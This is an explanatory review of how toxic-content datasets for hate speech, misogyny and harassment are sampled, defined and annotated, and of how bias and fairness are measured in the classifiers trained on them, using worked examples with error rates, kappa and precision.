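# Bias and fairness risks in datasets of hate speech, misogyny and harassment

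## How toxic-content datasets are made and how bias in them is measured

Toxic-content datasets are collections of texts labelled for hate, harassment, threats, sexual content or similar harms. Developers use them to train and test classifiers, which are programs that score new texts for each category of harm. Many datasets cover hate speech, meaning abuse aimed at a group or at a person for belonging to it. Others cover misogyny, harassment of individuals, or offensive language in general. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 such datasets in 36 languages.

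The labels come from annotators, who may be crowd workers, trained specialists or, increasingly, language models. People disagree about whether a given joke about a religion is hateful, and the classifier learns from whichever answer the dataset records. It may then flag harmless posts by one group more often than harmless posts by another, or miss more of the abuse aimed at one group. Several decisions can cause such a difference, and the easiest way to see them is to follow one post from the platform to the finished classifier.

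### From a post to a trained classifier

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built from the roughly 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022, so a German tweet from that day could have been included.

Dataset makers first choose a source, most often Twitter (now X), which supplied 70 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed. They then choose which posts to label. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four countries. Random sampling represents the platform accurately, but it is expensive because hate speech is rare. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, or about 140 in every 20,000.

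Most dataset makers search for hateful posts rather than sampling at random. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 datasets relied on searches for keywords or hashtags, 26 on posts sent to particular pages or accounts, and 25 on posts from particular users, with some combining these methods. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI's moderation system was built with active learning, in which an early version of the classifier helps select its own training examples. The classifier scored a large random batch of user traffic, and annotators then received a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The share of hateful texts was 3.09%, compared with 0.17% under random sampling. Training sets built by active learning or keyword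 search therefore no longer resemble the traffic they came from.

Dataset creators also decide which labels annotators can choose from. HateDay uses hateful, offensive and neutral, so annotators can label an insult that targets no group as offensive. In the 34 surveyed datasets with a yes-or-no label, they had to mark such an insult as either yes or no. The OpenAI system has five main categories, including sexual content and harassment, with finer grades of severity.

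Three annotators then read the German tweet. Tonneau and colleagues had trained them on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached a set level, and had told them to apply written guidelines strictly. This approach is called prescriptive annotation, while descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views. Of the 135 surveyed datasets, 78 came with no information on who the annotators were.

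Suppose two annotators mark the German tweet hateful and the third marks it offensive. HateDay uses the majority label, so the tweet is recorded as hateful and the final label doesn't reflect the third opinion. A simple majority vote is the most common rule, used in 48 of the surveyed datasets. In 27 others, additional annotators helped settle the label, and in eight the annotators met to discuss the case. Nine datasets dropped posts on which annotators disagreed, so they would have excluded this tweet.

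All three HateDay annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, and two out of three agreed on a further 6.4%. But the tweets they disagreed on outnumber the hateful ones by about nine to one, so the voting rule could decide a good part of what counts as hate, even if most of the disagreements are about whether a tweet is offensive or neutral. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) argue that merging votes is a choice about values as well as a technical one, because a single consensus label can erase minority viewpoints.

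Careful developers audit the labels before training a model. Markov and colleagues found that simple agreement between annotators and auditors was a poor measure of label quality, because nearly all texts are harmless and everyone agrees on those. For each category, they instead checked 10 texts that annotators had marked as undesired and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%. They also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. They flagged texts whose labels differed from the model's predictions and inspected a sample. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole flagged set. About half of the datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues have no clearly reported quality checks.

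Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The operator then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system removes a post or sends it to a human reviewer, because the dataset does not determine one.

### Who uses the datasets

Platforms are the most visible users. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) divides platforms' work into four stages: labelling, detection, review with appeals, and auditing. Language models now help at every stage, but large ones are often too slow and expensive to run on most posts, so smaller classifiers do most of the detection. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation.

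In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 540,000 tweets from the same day in 2022, each with three human labels. No score threshold let them catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The same was true of GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of scores, so platforms could use the scores to decide which tweets human reviewers should check first.

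Researchers use the datasets to build tools that measure, for example, how common hate is in a community. Such a tool can get the total right while misjudging many individual posts. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a 2026 audit of language models as annotators, tested the open model Zephyr, among others. Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful, exactly the true share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones. Its estimate was accurate because it wrongly flagged about as many tweets as it missed.

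Developers of language models are the third group of users. Markov and colleagues list several purposes: screening what users type and what the model replies, filtering training text for new models, and evaluating finished models. A skew in a dataset can therefore affect systems that are not used to moderate social networks.

### Three things called bias

Writers on this subject use "bias" to mean a skewed dataset, skewed labels or unequal errors in the trained system. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) distinguish these meanings in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*.

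A dataset is skewed when its texts differ from those the classifier will be used on, which Shah and colleagues call selection bias. They give the example of software for analyzing grammar that was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and made more mistakes the less an author resembled the newspaper's writers of the 1980s and 1990s. Whether a dataset is skewed therefore depends on its use. A collection of tweets may suit a study of Twitter but be unsuitable for a classifier in a school's chat service.

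Label bias occurs when annotators make errors that depend on the group, such as misreading African American English as offensive. It can occur even in a representative sample, and adding more posts does not fix it if the same annotators keep making the same mistake.

Unequal errors, which Shah and colleagues call error disparity, are a property of the trained system in a particular use. They often follow from the other two, but training can also add its own skew. In a set of image captions studied in 2017, 58% of the captions placing a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but models trained on the set predicted women 63% of the time. Auditors who find unequal errors therefore still need to trace the cause.

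### Error rates, precision and agreement

Take a group whose members write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. A classifier flags 80 of the hateful posts and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Five common measures follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of posts that are hateful: 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
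- The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that it catches: 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 80 of 125, or 64%.

Wrongly flagged posts raise the false positive rate and lower precision. The false positive rate is the chance that a harmless post is flagged, which matters to people who write such posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are actually toxic, which matters to a moderator working through a queue of them.

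All of these figures except the base rate change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless text. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it, often called average precision, summarizes the curve in one number. A classifier that ranks every hateful post above every harmless one scores 1, and one that ranks at random scores roughly the base rate.

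This dependence on the base rate makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. In 2024, Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck (a suite of short test sentences), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay's random tweets. Part of the fall comes from the lower base rate. With the error rates in the example above, a classifier would have a precision of about 10% on tweets of which 0.7% are hateful. The rest comes from tweets that are harder to classify, especially offensive ones that target no group, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

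McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that average precision rewards corrections among high-scoring cases more than corrections among lower-scoring ones, and can therefore favour the group with the higher base rate. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive cases. Choosing the changes that most improved overall average precision helped the first group and worsened the ranking within the second. On real data, the effect was clear only where base rates differed widely.

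Kappa compares annotators with one another and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

If two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 posts as hateful, with 25 posts in common, they agree on 950 posts, or 95%. But two people who each marked 5% of posts at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. It better reflects how well the annotators agree on what is hateful, because they agreed on only a third of the 75 posts that either of them marked.

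Kappa becomes unstable when one label is very common. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports a kappa of −0.11 on ratings that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, kappa was 0 whenever one annotator gave every item the same label. Even a stable kappa does not show why annotators disagree. Xu and Jurgens point out that agreement measures do not separate disagreement caused by careless annotators from disagreement over texts that can reasonably be read in two ways.

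### Fairness tests and why they conflict

A fairness test compares groups, and a post can be by a group, meaning a member wrote it, or about a group, meaning it mentions or targets the group. A Muslim woman's post about football is by a Muslim but not about Muslims, while a stranger's attack on her religion is about Muslims but probably not by one. Moderation can silence members of a group by wrongly flagging their posts, or leave them exposed by missing hateful posts about the group. Posts about a group are easier to study because the evidence is in the text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), for instance, compares comments that mention an identity with the rest. Information about authors is scarcer. In the 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues, even location was available for only about a quarter of users.

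The most familiar test is equal error rates, which requires that harmless posts be equally likely to be wrongly flagged in every group, and hateful posts equally likely to be missed. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) lists measures of the gaps in both rates. Equal precision requires that flagged posts be equally likely to be toxic in every group. Calibration extends this to every score, so that 0.8 means the same chance of toxicity for all groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) treats a failure of calibration as a fairness violation in its own right.

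The identity-swap test replaces one identity word in a post with another and checks whether the classifier's toxicity score changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The test applies only to posts about groups, and some scores should change. "Gay" is often used as an insult in online forums and "straight" is not, so swapping them can turn an abusive phrase into one that is only odd. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on comments that human raters had judged harmless, where a swap is less likely to create real abuse. They also showed that a classifier can pass either this test or a test of equal error rates while failing the other.

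Recent models still sometimes fail the swap test. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran 421 sentence templates from HateCheck through four language models, inserting each of seven groups in turn. On the full suite, the average of each model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones was above 95%. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Apparent gaps in false positives mostly disappeared when the wording was identical, because they came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for certain groups. A raw comparison of error rates can therefore reflect differences in the sentences used for each group as well as differences in how a model treats the groups.

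Equal error rates and equal precision can conflict even when the labels are right and the classifier treats both groups alike. If the earlier example included a second group, also with 1,000 posts but only 20 hateful ones, the same error rates would produce lower precision for that group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 980 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 16 |
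| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 49 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

The classifier's error rates are exactly equal across the groups, but its precision is far from equal, since three in four flags on the second group's posts are wrong.

Odds show why. A hateful post is 16 times as likely as a harmless one to receive a flag (80% against 5%), and this holds in both groups. In the first group there is 1 hateful post for every 9 harmless ones, so among flagged posts the ratio is 16 to 9, which is 64%. In the second there is 1 for every 49, and the ratio among flagged posts is 16 to 49, or about 25%. The same multiplier applied to different starting odds must give different results. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relation in one equation:

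FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR),

where *p* is the base rate, PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If precision and the false negative rate are equal across groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates have to differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) names the two ways out: equal base rates, or a classifier that separates the two kinds of case perfectly.

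A developer can choose which equality to give up. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that equal recall and equal precision can coexist if false positive rates differ. To achieve both in the example, the classifier would have to flag only 9 of the second group's 980 harmless posts, a rate of 0.9% against 5% for the first group. Harmless authors in the first group would then be more than five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Keeping the 5% rate for both groups would make precision unequal, because the second group's precision would reach only 29% even if the classifier caught all 20 of its hateful posts.

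Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score American courts used to predict reoffending, but the equation holds for any yes-or-no classifier. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) derives a similar conflict, between equal accuracy and equal error rates, for the groups that posts are about. Base rates differ on social media. In HateDay, 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.2% from Kenya.

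Which fairness test should take priority depends on what happens to a flagged post. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most where a positive result only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates where it leads straight to a penalty. By that reasoning, automatic deletion calls for equal false positive rates, and referral to human reviewers calls for equal false negative rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, starting from their conflict with calibration whenever base rates differ. The objection has some force, because differing base rates alone can produce a gap in false positive rates. But wrongly deleting a harmless post still harms the person who wrote it, whatever caused the gap.

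Both tests also depend on the labels being correct. Suppose 40 of the first group's 100 "hateful" posts were harmless posts that annotators had misread, and the classifier learned to flag them at the same 80% rate as the other 60. The measured false positive rate would still be 5% and the measured precision 64%, but the true figures would be about 8% and 38%. Finding the difference would require rereading the posts.

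## What counts as undesired content, misogyny or harassment

Readers can tell whether a post is mislabeled only if they know what the label covers. Datasets often apply different rules for the labels "hateful" and "harassing", so the same sentence can be labeled abusive in one and harmless in another. The category list for OpenAI's moderation system is one of the more detailed sets of rules a company has published.

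### OpenAI's category list

Three of the five categories that Markov and colleagues use have levels of severity and exempt classes, which annotators must mark as harmless.

| Category | Undesired, most severe first | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Involves minors; shows acts that could be illegal in real life; other erotic content | Medical text, sex education, other non-erotic text |
| Hate | Threatens a group or calls for violence against it; derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | Neutral mentions of a group; quoting hate in order to comment on it |
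| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic description or support (no levels) | None listed |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy real people, or make harassment likelier (no levels) | None listed |

The classifier gives each text eight scores, one for each of the five categories and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence.

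OpenAI used prescriptive annotation. Markov and colleagues report that vague instructions made annotators rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels hindered the model's training. They therefore held regular calibration sessions on borderline cases and on texts where the outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors. After each session they added examples and clarified the definitions. The severity levels also helped, because annotators could put a call to kill a group in a different class from a claim that its members are dishonest.

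In the audits, the auditor's label counted as correct. This makes the labels consistent with OpenAI's policy, but calibrated annotators follow the policy even if they think it is wrong, so high agreement is not evidence that the policy is good.

Harassment has the loosest definition of the five, and the definition is partly circular because it includes text that makes harassment more likely. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was still working on the category and had not released it. On production traffic, a classifier trained on all the available data reached an average precision of 0.45 for harassment and 0.84 for hate, although harassment was about three times as common in random samples. The loose definition may be one reason for the lower score. Another is that harassment often depends on who is being addressed, which a single text may not reveal.

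Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data comes from a US-centred context and that they designed the categories to fit it. For sexual content, "illegal" means roughly what is illegal in the United States. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English. Markov and colleagues advise anyone using the categories elsewhere to evaluate them critically first.

### How mismatched definitions look like differences in quality

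Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was built to score comments for toxicity. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition depends on how readers are likely to react and doesn't require a target group or a threat. Swearing at a referee could therefore be toxic without fitting any of OpenAI's five categories.

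Markov and colleagues compared the two systems on several test sets. Where the categories differed, they paired the nearest ones. The table gives average precision for some of the pairs. Scores are comparable only within a row, because base rates differ between rows.

| Test set and label | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own set: sexual content | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Jigsaw comments: obscene | 0.95 | 0.84 |
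| OpenAI's own set: violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Jigsaw comments: threat | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI's own set: harassment | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Jigsaw comments: toxic | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| OpenAI's own set: hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Jigsaw comments: identity hate | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| TweetEval tweets: hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stormfront forum posts: hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |

OpenAI's classifier did better than Perspective on every label both systems could score in OpenAI's own test set, but Perspective did better on four of the five Jigsaw labels. If a company tested the two classifiers on only one of these datasets, its choice would probably depend on which one it used.

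The pairings explain much of the reversal. OpenAI's classifier had to use its sexual-content score for "obscene" and its harassment score for "toxic". The sexual-content score should be low for a comment that merely swears. On OpenAI's set, Perspective's harassment score was the highest of its toxicity, severe toxicity, insult and threat scores, so plain rudeness could raise it. Unfamiliar text is a weaker explanation, at least for OpenAI's classifier, because its training data included about half of Jigsaw's training comments.

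The two systems' definitions are closest for hate, and the ranking does not reverse in that category. OpenAI's classifier led on all four test sets, which suggests a real advantage, though a small one outside its own data.

"Hate speech" has no standard meaning. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) list five things that a definition should settle: which groups count as targets, whether dominant groups are included, whether the speaker's identity matters, how the text must refer to the group, and what consequences the text might have. Of the 20 English datasets they checked, 18 name their target groups, but only four restrict them to non-dominant groups, and none takes the speaker into account. Seven do not specify any consequence, such as inciting violence or insulting the group.

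A dataset's labels may cover less than its users expect. One widely used collection of tweets labels only racism and sexism, so a classifier trained on it would have no examples of hatred towards disabled people to learn from.

### Misogyny

Misogyny datasets differ on whether politely worded prejudice counts, and on when an insult to one woman becomes an attack on her as a woman.

In *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) labelled Reddit conversations, mostly from communities that earlier research had linked to misogyny. They distinguish misogynistic slurs, threatening or disrespectful treatment, derogation and gendered personal attacks. Annotators resolved every disagreement by consensus in weekly meetings. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built a larger dataset for a public competition. They chose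 the term "sexism" to include subtler prejudice, because they take misogyny to mean expressions of hate. Their four categories are threats, derogation, animosity (which includes stereotypes and backhanded compliments) and prejudiced discussion, such as denying that discrimination exists.

Two datasets from November 2026 extend this work beyond English. *MISO-BR* (Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti, 2026) covers Brazilian Portuguese. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) contains comments on a controversy involving one famous woman, first annotated by two language models.

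| Dataset | What counts | Texts | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues | Abuse of women or a related group, such as feminists | 6,383 Reddit posts and comments | Six trained annotators | Kappa 0.48 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Abuse of women based on gender, open or implicit | 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab | 19 trained women | Majority matched reference labels on 96% of 200 test entries |
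| Passos and colleagues | Hostile comments motivated by female gender | 896 texts from X and an older dataset | Three non-specialists, one of them a woman | Kappa 0.79 |
| Gajewska | Hostility, contempt or prejudice towards women, or towards a person for being a woman | 867 Facebook comments | GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, with an expert settling disputes | Kappa with the expert 0.60 and 0.53 |

The Brazilian annotators' kappa is much higher than the Reddit annotators', but most of the gap could come from the sampling. Passos and colleagues warn against comparing kappas between datasets with different shares of misogyny. Their annotators agreed 89.5% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 50.3% agreement because the texts were split almost evenly between misogynistic and not. In the Reddit data, about 10.6% of the labels are misogynistic, which puts chance agreement at about 81%. At that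 level, 89.5% agreement would give a kappa of (0.895 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or roughly 0.45, slightly below what the Reddit annotators achieved. This comparison is approximate, because raw agreement would not stay exactly the same with fewer misogynistic texts.

The 96% reported by Kirk and colleagues also needs careful interpretation. They gave the same 200 entries to 176 crowd workers, whose majority vote labelled nearly everything sexist, so it was right on 96% of the sexist entries but only 4% of the others. The trained women did much better, but they had to pass a 200-entry screening test to get the job, so their close match with the reference labels partly reflects selection.

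Annotators in three of these projects had trouble telling misogyny from personal attacks whose target happens to be a woman. Passos and colleagues separate the two, but their annotators split two to one on a remark that amounts to "What a silly woman!". Kirk and colleagues found that annotators had wrongly labelled some ordinary insults to individual women as sexist. In the Reddit data, 64 personal attacks were aimed at women, and the final labels mark 32 as misogynistic and 32 as not. Agreement on the misogynistic ones was the lowest for any category, with a kappa of 0.15. Whether an insult is about gender depends on the writer's motive, and the text often gives little evidence of that.

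The Polish dataset has a separate class for gender stereotyping, defined as general claims about women without open hostility. Gajewska's example is a jibe that a country woman can leave the cowshed but the cowshed will never leave her. The jibe is openly hostile, and it mocks the woman's rural origins at least as much as her gender. Annotators who learned the class from this example could apply it differently from those who learned it from the definition.

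A detector for harmful language in general is also a poor substitute for a misogyny detector. Gajewska trained a Polish version of BERT, a small language model, on posts from the site Wykop labelled for harmful content. Its F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.875 on other Wykop posts but 0.568 on comments labelled for misogyny. The same model reached 0.753 when trained on misogyny comments. These comments also came from another site and concerned a single scandal, so it is unclear how much of the drop the change in definition caused.

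### Harassment

Definitions of harassment usually focus on what happens to the target, and the target's group may be irrelevant. A campaign against a neighbour over a parking space can therefore be harassment without being hate speech. Hate speech does not have to target a particular person, so a racist essay addressed to no one can qualify even if it harasses nobody.

Early datasets did not always separate harassment from hate speech. For *A Large Labeled Corpus for Online Harassment Research*, Golbeck and colleagues (2017) labelled 35,000 tweets, about 15% of them as harassment. They developed their labelling rules from the tweets themselves (grounded theory), but their search terms included a white supremacist hashtag, so the tweets that shaped the rules were skewed towards group hatred. A classifier trained on this corpus may therefore detect racist slogans more reliably than stalking.

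Sexual harassment and sexism overlap only partly. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse directed at conversational AI systems, eight gender studies students labelled both. They judged 47% of the sexist examples to be sexual harassment as well, but only about 22% of the sexual harassment to be sexist. Some of the annotators, however, regarded all sexual harassment as sexist because they saw it as rooted in misogyny. A moderation team that merged the two labels would implicitly adopt this view.

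Cyberbullying datasets come closest to the ordinary meaning of harassment. In *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text* (2018), trained linguists agreed with a kappa of 0.69 on Dutch posts and 0.59 on English ones. They found defamation especially hard to recognise, understandably, since a damaging claim about a stranger looks much the same whether it is true or false.

### Five hard cases

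Definitions differ on whether a gendered insult counts as undesired content when two friends greet each other with it. Kirk and colleagues count casual use of such words as sexist even when the writer attacks nobody, and this class makes up 19% of their sexist entries. Passos and colleagues would probably call the greeting neutral, because they told the language model that pre-selected their texts to check first whether an offensive word was a form of address within a community, such as between fans and an artist. Under the criteria of Khurana and colleagues, the answer can depend on who is speaking. Members of a group may reclaim a word used against them, though they can also use it to justify the abuse. This rule works only if the dataset records something about the speaker. Kirk and colleagues, however, stored no user information, to protect privacy.

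A woman may post an abusive message she has received to show others what she puts up with. OpenAI's rules exempt hateful text quoted for commentary and neutral depictions of violence in context, but it is unclear whether a quotation posted without comment would qualify. The harassment category has no such exemption, so an annotator could still mark her post as undesired if the message was a personal attack. Quotation was also one of the main sources of disagreement in the Brazilian data, and *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022) describes special guidelines for reported sexism, even though seven of its eight annotators were experienced moderators. In the Reddit data, annotators initially applied 188 labels for speech that challenges misogyny, and only 10 remained after group discussions. Removing a victim's post by mistake would be particularly unfair, because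 the system is meant to protect victims.

Markov and colleagues use the sentence "I will kill you" to show the limits of their categories. They label it as violence but accept that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. The label describes the words, and the operator decides how to respond to them. For example, a writing app could ignore the violence score in stories but act on it in private messages. This approach fails if someone trains a filter on the labels alone and applies it everywhere.

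Definitions differ on polite sexist claims. Kirk and colleagues class "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as a backhanded compliment and therefore as sexist. It would probably be misogyny under the rules of Guest and colleagues, which include belittling statements about women's physical weakness. It would fit Gajewska's stereotyping class better than the misogyny class. The Brazilian definition requires hostility, which is hard to find in the sentence. Perspective's definition covers it only if readers would be offended enough to leave the discussion.

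Annotators rarely agree on such statements. *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports that in the data of Kirk and colleagues, all three annotators gave the same fine-grained label 15% of the time on average. The rate was 28.9% for casual slurs and 0% for backhanded compliments, so every backhanded compliment label depends on a majority or an expert's decision. Classifiers have had similar trouble. In 2023, the competition's ten best systems all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test entries. Most of these were sexist posts that the systems missed, and 41% of the missed posts were in the animosity category.

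Whether a message is harassment can depend on the messages sent before it. "Thinking of you again today" is harmless when sent once, but it is harassment if the same man has already sent it to a woman 49 times after she asked him to stop. OpenAI's definition covers text that could torment someone, so in principle it includes the fiftieth message, but an annotator who sees only that message has no reason to mark it.

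*Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022) names repetition and an imbalance of power as two defining features of cyberbullying that dataset makers should take into account. Newer datasets therefore label whole sessions, meaning a post together with its replies. *SCCD* (2025) introduced the first public Chinese dataset of this kind, with labels for individual comments and a low, medium or high severity for each session. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) describes another session-based dataset, built from Twitter threads, with labels for the post, each reply, the whole session and the roles of bystanders. Labelling at several levels is expensive, so these datasets remain fairly small. They suit cases where a crowd attacks someone under one post, but messages from a stalker who writes once a week under different posts would still be spread across many sessions.

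Context can also matter within a single conversation. Guest and colleagues showed their annotators the earlier posts in each thread, but gave their classifier each post alone. It missed, for instance, a remark about tiny brains that was clearly about women only to someone who had read the earlier posts. Labels made with context will look like noise when the classifier doesn't have it. Kirk and colleagues had their annotators label comments in isolation, which may leave annotators guessing. When the researchers reviewed 100 entries that the best systems had all got wrong, they judged 24 of the labels to be mistaken, but thought nine of those could be read differently depending on the context or how the guidelines were interpreted.

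### One definition or many

A shared definition would remove one obstacle to comparing results. Passos and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 for their best model, while the first published result on an earlier Brazilian dataset was 0.57. They decline to claim an improvement because the two datasets differ in definition, sampling, annotators and the share of abusive posts, and no one can tell which of these produced the gap.

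It would also let researchers pool scarce examples. One general Brazilian dataset of about 21,000 tweets has a misogyny label, but its three annotators agreed on only 29 cases. Pooling data with different definitions is risky. Public academic datasets helped Markov and colleagues build an early version of their classifier, but once they had enough labels of their own, adding such data could reduce its performance.

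Khurana and colleagues argue that each use needs its own definition. A platform may want a broad definition to keep its users comfortable, whereas a tool for prosecutors should flag only what the law punishes. No single definition could match the law in both Belgium and the Netherlands, because Belgium protects groups defined by their language and the Netherlands does not. Dutch law protects the members of a religion but leaves ample room to criticize the religion itself.

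The objections to a universal definition are stronger for the final verdict than for the observations that lead to it. People who disagree about whether a post should count as hate speech may still agree that it names a protected group and contains a threat. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by having a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a text, starting with whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile towards that group. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules, turns the answers into a label. The questions stay the same for every dataset, so only the tree has to be trained on each dataset's own labels.

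Conventional classifiers usually scored higher on the dataset they were trained on, but the checklist generalised better when Girón and colleagues tested a different one. This would make sense if conventional training teaches a classifier the peculiarities of one dataset's definition. The conventional method may still be better for a platform with plenty of its own labels. A checklist is more attractive to a small platform that has to use training data from elsewhere, and it lets anyone read and dispute the definition's rules in the tree. But the system checks one text at a time, so it could not recognise the fiftieth message without a record of the other 49.

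## How the choice of texts ties identity words to hate

Annotators label only the texts they receive, and a classifier learns only from those texts. If most posts about immigrants in a dataset are attacks, the classifier will learn to treat the word "immigrants" as a sign of hate, however carefully the team defined hate. Many datasets have this flaw because hateful posts are hard to find.

### Why developers search for hate

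Markov and colleagues found that 0.17% of randomly sampled texts were hateful, so annotators would have to read almost 600 texts, on average, to find one hateful example. Hateful threats made up only 0.03%, so collecting 1,000 of them by random sampling would mean labelling more than three million texts.

Developers therefore collect texts where hate is likely. Some take posts from forums known for it, as Guest and colleagues did for their Reddit data. Others search by keyword, which can produce an almost entirely hateful collection. *Hate Lingo* (2018) gathered tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of hate expressions. To find attacks on individuals, the researchers kept only tweets that also mentioned another account and used a word such as "you". Annotators judged 97.8% of a sample of these tweets to be hateful. Such data suits a study of how people express hate, but a classifier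 trained on it would have almost no examples of harmless uses of the same words.

OpenAI's active learning instead used classifier scores to select texts. It combined a random stream with streams of texts that had high or uncertain scores. The random stream kept part of the training data similar to real traffic. The uncertain texts were useful because their labels are the most informative for setting the classifier's decision boundary.

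To test the method, Markov and colleagues began with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds of selection. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. Hate made up 3.09% of the texts chosen by active learning, 18 times its share in the random sample. About 40% of the chosen texts had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Classifiers also improved more in every category when trained on the chosen texts than when trained on random ones.

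### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

Hate speech targets groups, so hateful texts mention groups more often than other texts. Suppose a million texts include 1,700 hateful ones, the rate in OpenAI's traffic, and that 340 of the hateful texts and 3,060 of the harmless ones mention immigrants. In a random sample of these texts, 10% of those mentioning immigrants would then be hateful.

Suppose a developer keeps every hateful text but only one in 19 harmless ones, which raises the share of hateful texts to about 3.1%. All 340 hateful mentions of immigrants remain, but only about 160 harmless ones, so 68% of the mentions are now hateful.

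The operator could correct this distortion alone fairly easily by raising the threshold, because the odds of hate have risen 19-fold whatever words a text contains. But a search for hostile phrases also changes which harmless texts enter the dataset. It finds posts attacking immigrants and skips posts about an immigrant's new restaurant. If this removes three-quarters of the remaining harmless mentions, only 40 are left and 89% of the mentions are hateful. Raising the threshold can't fix that, because the word is now more strongly associated with hate than other words are. The classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word as evidence of hate, and then wrongly flag ordinary posts that contain it.

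Active learning can counteract some of this because, unlike a keyword search, it uses annotators' labels to update how it selects posts. If an early classifier links a word too strongly to hate, harmless posts containing that word get high scores, so they go to annotators and enter the training set with the correct label.

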